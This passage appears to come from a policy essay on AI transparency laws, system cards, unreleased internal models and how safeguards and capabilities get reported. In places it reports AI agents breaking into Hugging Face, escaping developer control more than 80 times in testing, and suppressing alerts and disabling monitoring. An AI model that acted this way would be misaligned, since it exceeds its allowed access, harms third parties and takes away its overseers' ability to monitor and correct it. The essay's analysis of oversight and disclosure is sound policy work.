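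Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these summaries or the incident reports through a records request. In the documents they publish, developers may redact trade secrets and details that would threaten security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

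### Enforcement so far

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework called for special protections against deceptive or uncontrolled behavior in models with high cybersecurity risk, and the group found no sign that OpenAI had applied them. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the framework required these protections only when high cybersecurity risk was combined with long-range autonomy. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

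The dispute exposes a weakness in a law that holds companies to their own promises, because a company can defend itself by pointing out that it wrote them vaguely. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought SB 53 required very little of developers beyond choosing a safety plan and being honest about it.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, but his two claims rest on laws older than SB 53, against unfair competition and public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that he wants court orders, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. A breach of SB 53 could still matter in such a case, because the state's unfair-competition law covers unlawful business practices.

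In *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public when it described its monitoring as robust and its test environments as secure. These statements concern how OpenAI tests models, not what its products can do, but a ruling could help establish how far courts will hold developers to what they publish about safety. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the state had singled out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has found. According to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, he also pointed to a technical report and an independent report OpenAI had published.

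The case may also bring out information that no disclosure law requires. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta complains that the company answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, while OpenAI denies stonewalling. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) quotes Stanford law professor Daniel Ho, who thinks discovery, when the parties must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account. That depends on the two sides not settling first.

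### New York and Congress

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Act's transparency reports as identical to California's. Developers will therefore be as free to omit test configurations and changes to safeguards as they are in California, and the rule on false statements is also the same. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so no one can have enforced it yet.

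The text published by the New York State Senate gives officials somewhat more control than California's. A large developer must file a statement of its ownership and contacts before developing or operating a frontier model in the state. A new office in the Department of Financial Services must approve any change to the three-month schedule for summaries of internal risk. The office may also consider further requirements for reporting and publication, so it could probably make developers state the tested configuration without a new law.

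Congress might override both states. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would stop states from adding new duties in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that in November one of the bill's two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting states keep stronger rules than the federal ones. Under that proposal, New York's office could go further than Congress if its rule were judged more protective. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, wants one national standard because states might define AI products differently.

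### Models that stay inside the company

The state laws require a public report only when a developer "deploys" a model, which means making it available to others for use. Giving an outside evaluator temporary access doesn't count. The EU AI Act likewise excludes models in research and development that haven't reached the market. A developer may therefore use a model for months before having to publish anything about it.

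On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *New Math from OpenAI*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so the model solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them.

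Outsiders could check much of this without access to the model. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can verify, according to the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics. A correct proof is almost the strongest evidence possible of a capability. But a mathematician with a ChatGPT subscription can't use it to predict what ChatGPT will do, because OpenAI did not sell access to the model that wrote the proof.

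SB 53 probably required no transparency report for this release, because OpenAI published the model's output without deploying the model. The confidential summaries for the state cover only catastrophic risk, so they would include a model's mathematical ability only if OpenAI thought it relevant to that risk.

Leaving out internal models can distort estimates of how fast AI is improving. In November, METR reported on a review inside Anthropic from August to October. METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that someone who looked only at public models could still claim that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. The unreleased models made that claim untenable. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra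 thought the findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for a dramatic acceleration.

Internal models can also harm people who will never use them. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI had not released one of the two models involved in the break-in. Officials have trouble distinguishing internal models from released ones. Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, which announces a demand by 15 states, says that OpenAI "released" the experimental model in July, when it was actually testing it. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A card that covers only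 released products would give no warning of such problems.

### The unrestricted model or the product

People who want system cards to report the unrestricted model's capabilities point to what could happen if someone stole the weights or found a jailbreak. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise describes capability thresholds as abilities that would be intolerably risky without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic training build a biological weapon. Testing a model with its safeguards on can't establish whether it has such an ability. Developers also run unprotected models themselves. Bonta notes in his complaint that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models but deliberately leaves them off in some experiments.

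However, reporting only the unrestricted model's capabilities exaggerates the danger to the public. The risk also depends on how hard the safeguards are to bypass, and a developer with excellent safeguards would look no safer than one with none. Defenders of this approach can reply that nobody knows how to measure that difficulty well. Testers can count successful exploits, but they can't show that no one will find a new jailbreak later. Reporting capabilities separately from the evidence about safeguards is therefore safer, because readers still know what the model could do if the safeguards fail.

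The case for reporting the deployed product's performance is that customers rely on published scores. A bank that buys a coding agent because of its score bears the loss if the product can't match it. LMArena complained about Llama 4 on similar grounds, and OpenAI itself has told the US government that disclosure documents should usually cover the whole system.

Deployed capabilities are hard to report because customers don't all get the same product, and the product keeps changing. Flagged requests to Fable 5 had different outcomes in the app and the API, and Anthropic changed the safeguards at least twice in the first month. A careful measurement could be out of date before anyone read it. But developers don't have to measure every case. Dated results for the default settings on the main interfaces would cover most people, and developers know what those settings are.

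A system card that gave scores both with and without safeguards would serve readers who need either one, since they can't work out one score from the other without knowing how often the safeguards intervene.

### Secrets and outside checks

Developers also have reasons to withhold detail. For METR's November report, Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models, internal forecasts and interviews with researchers, then removed much of the evidence from the published version. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining the speedup was commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks that worried METR.

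METR wrote in its summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations, so the public had to rely on METR's judgment more than METR thought ideal. The redactions included an analysis of what might slow progress, so readers could not assess for themselves whether the acceleration would continue.

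McCandlish's side can answer that METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to disclose whether they depended on redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures are much better than an unexplained omission, but readers must still trust a small organization whose access depends on the company's invitation.

Secrecy is also easier to justify for some facts than for others. A rival could learn something from the methods behind a research speedup, but almost nothing from the reasoning effort behind a benchmark score. Hiding whether a classifier is active does little to stop attackers, who can find out by sending a request. Protecting secrets is therefore a weak reason to leave out the test conditions that customers most need.

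### Mythos Preview and the charge of marketing

In April 2026, Anthropic warned that Claude Mythos Preview had dangerous hacking skills and gave access only to selected organisations. Everyone else could read hundreds of pages about the model but could not run it. Some critics thought this looked like advertising. *AI companies use fear as a marketing strategy for their powerful systems*, by the journalist Thomas Germain, makes this argument about AI companies in general, according to a summary of the article. Germain argues that a company that calls its own product too dangerous to release attracts attention, appears responsible and creates demand without having to show customers that the product works.

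Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that Anthropic's approach was "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to announcing a bomb and then offering to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) adds that Altman thought some people used safety to justify keeping AI in few hands, and that OpenAI would lean towards broader releases. He gave a fuller reason for this elsewhere, writing with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the future would be safer if more people had powerful AI and could help society adapt to it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

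Altman was criticizing a direct competitor, and his own company was already restricting access. OpenAI had started its trusted access programme for security work in February, two months before he spoke. In September it announced GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench but reserved the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities for approved users. It later opened the specialist model GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers, after the model found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, according to The Vanguard. Announcing an alarming ability and selling controlled access to it is close to what Altman had mocked. OpenAI released Astra to the public with limits, so he can still claim to favor broader access than Anthropic offered in April.

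OpenAI's later conduct suggests that developers see real danger in these abilities, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic's claims were accurate, because both companies could be using the same sales technique. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview on simulated networks were better evidence. However, those networks had no active defenders, and most potential customers still could not try the model on their own work.

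A developer that withholds a model can still publish results that outsiders can check. Mathematicians can check a proof, and Mozilla can confirm whether each reported flaw in Firefox exists. Such results establish that the system found something real, but developers usually leave out how much computation it took and how many false reports people had to discard, which a buyer would want to know.

How much doubt is sensible depends on what the reader has to decide. A buyer loses little by waiting for an independent test. Someone who defends a network may lose a great deal. If preparing costs c and an attack on an unprepared network would cost L, and if preparing would prevent the loss, it is worth preparing whenever the probability p that the attack will come satisfies

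p > c ÷ L

If preparing costs $100,000 and the possible loss is $10 million, a 1% chance of that loss is enough to justify preparing. A security team can therefore reasonably act on a claim that the purchasing department treats as advertising.

### Proposals for better reporting

Developers already have much of the information that readers lack. For each important test, a card could give the scores of the unrestricted model, the default product and any fallback model. Anthropic's June card did this for Mythos 5, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on several tests. STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, covers some of the settings that developers should report with such scores.

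Testing every configuration would be expensive. With three levels of access, five effort settings and two scaffolds, a developer would have to run each test in 30 configurations. Changing one setting at a time from the default would take only eight (1 + 2 + 4 + 1). This would show the effect of each setting but could miss combined effects, such as a classifier that interrupts only the long runs at high effort. A ninth run with the least restricted access, the highest effort and the better scaffold would give risk assessors the figure they need.

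Readers also need to know how often safeguards trigger, by subject and by type of work. An overall rate is not enough, because the same rate can include very different numbers of false alarms. Suppose 1% of sessions are harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of those but also flags 4% of the harmless ones. It flags about 5% of all sessions, and about 80% of its flags are false alarms. If 4% of sessions are harmful and the classifier flags only 1% of the harmless ones, it still flags about 5% of all sessions, but only about 20% of its flags are false alarms. Developers should therefore have people review a sample of flagged sessions and publish the share that were harmless. Publishing rates for broad subjects would give attackers little help.

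A dated change log would help when a service changes but its card does not. It should list changes to the weights, classifiers, fallback model, default effort and standing instructions, along with the published scores that each change might affect. Developers change their services too often to repeat every test, but they could rerun a small fixed set on the public service after each significant change. This might also catch accidental faults like those in Claude in 2025. Developers should also label each response with the model that produced it.

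Outside testers could check these figures if developers gave them suitable access. A bill in the New York State Senate would make large developers hire an independent verifier every year to assess whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. The assessment would not establish whether the frameworks were any good, and each developer would choose and pay its own verifier. McCandlish mentions a separate commitment by Anthropic to embed outside evaluators in the company. To measure the gap between the capabilities a card reports and those of the product, evaluators would need the same model with its safeguards on and off, plus logs showing which model answered. They would also need the right to publish scores without the developer's approval, with redactions only for genuine secrets.

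Lawmakers may also need to reconsider which models require a report. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, posted on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. California and New York define a frontier model as one that took more. If Kaplan counted operations as the state laws do, including those for later fine-tuning, the laws did not require Anthropic to publish cards for those models. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figure.

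Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which make any fixed limit on computation less useful each year. If efficiency tripled annually, developers could reach the same ability after two years with a ninth of the computation. To keep up, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The duty to disclose could instead depend on measured capability. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify it. Capability scores are hard to predict before training, but computation is hard for outsiders to verify, since Kaplan reports that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. A capability threshold would also have to specify the safeguards, effort and scaffold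 for the test, or a developer could stay below it by choosing a weaker configuration.
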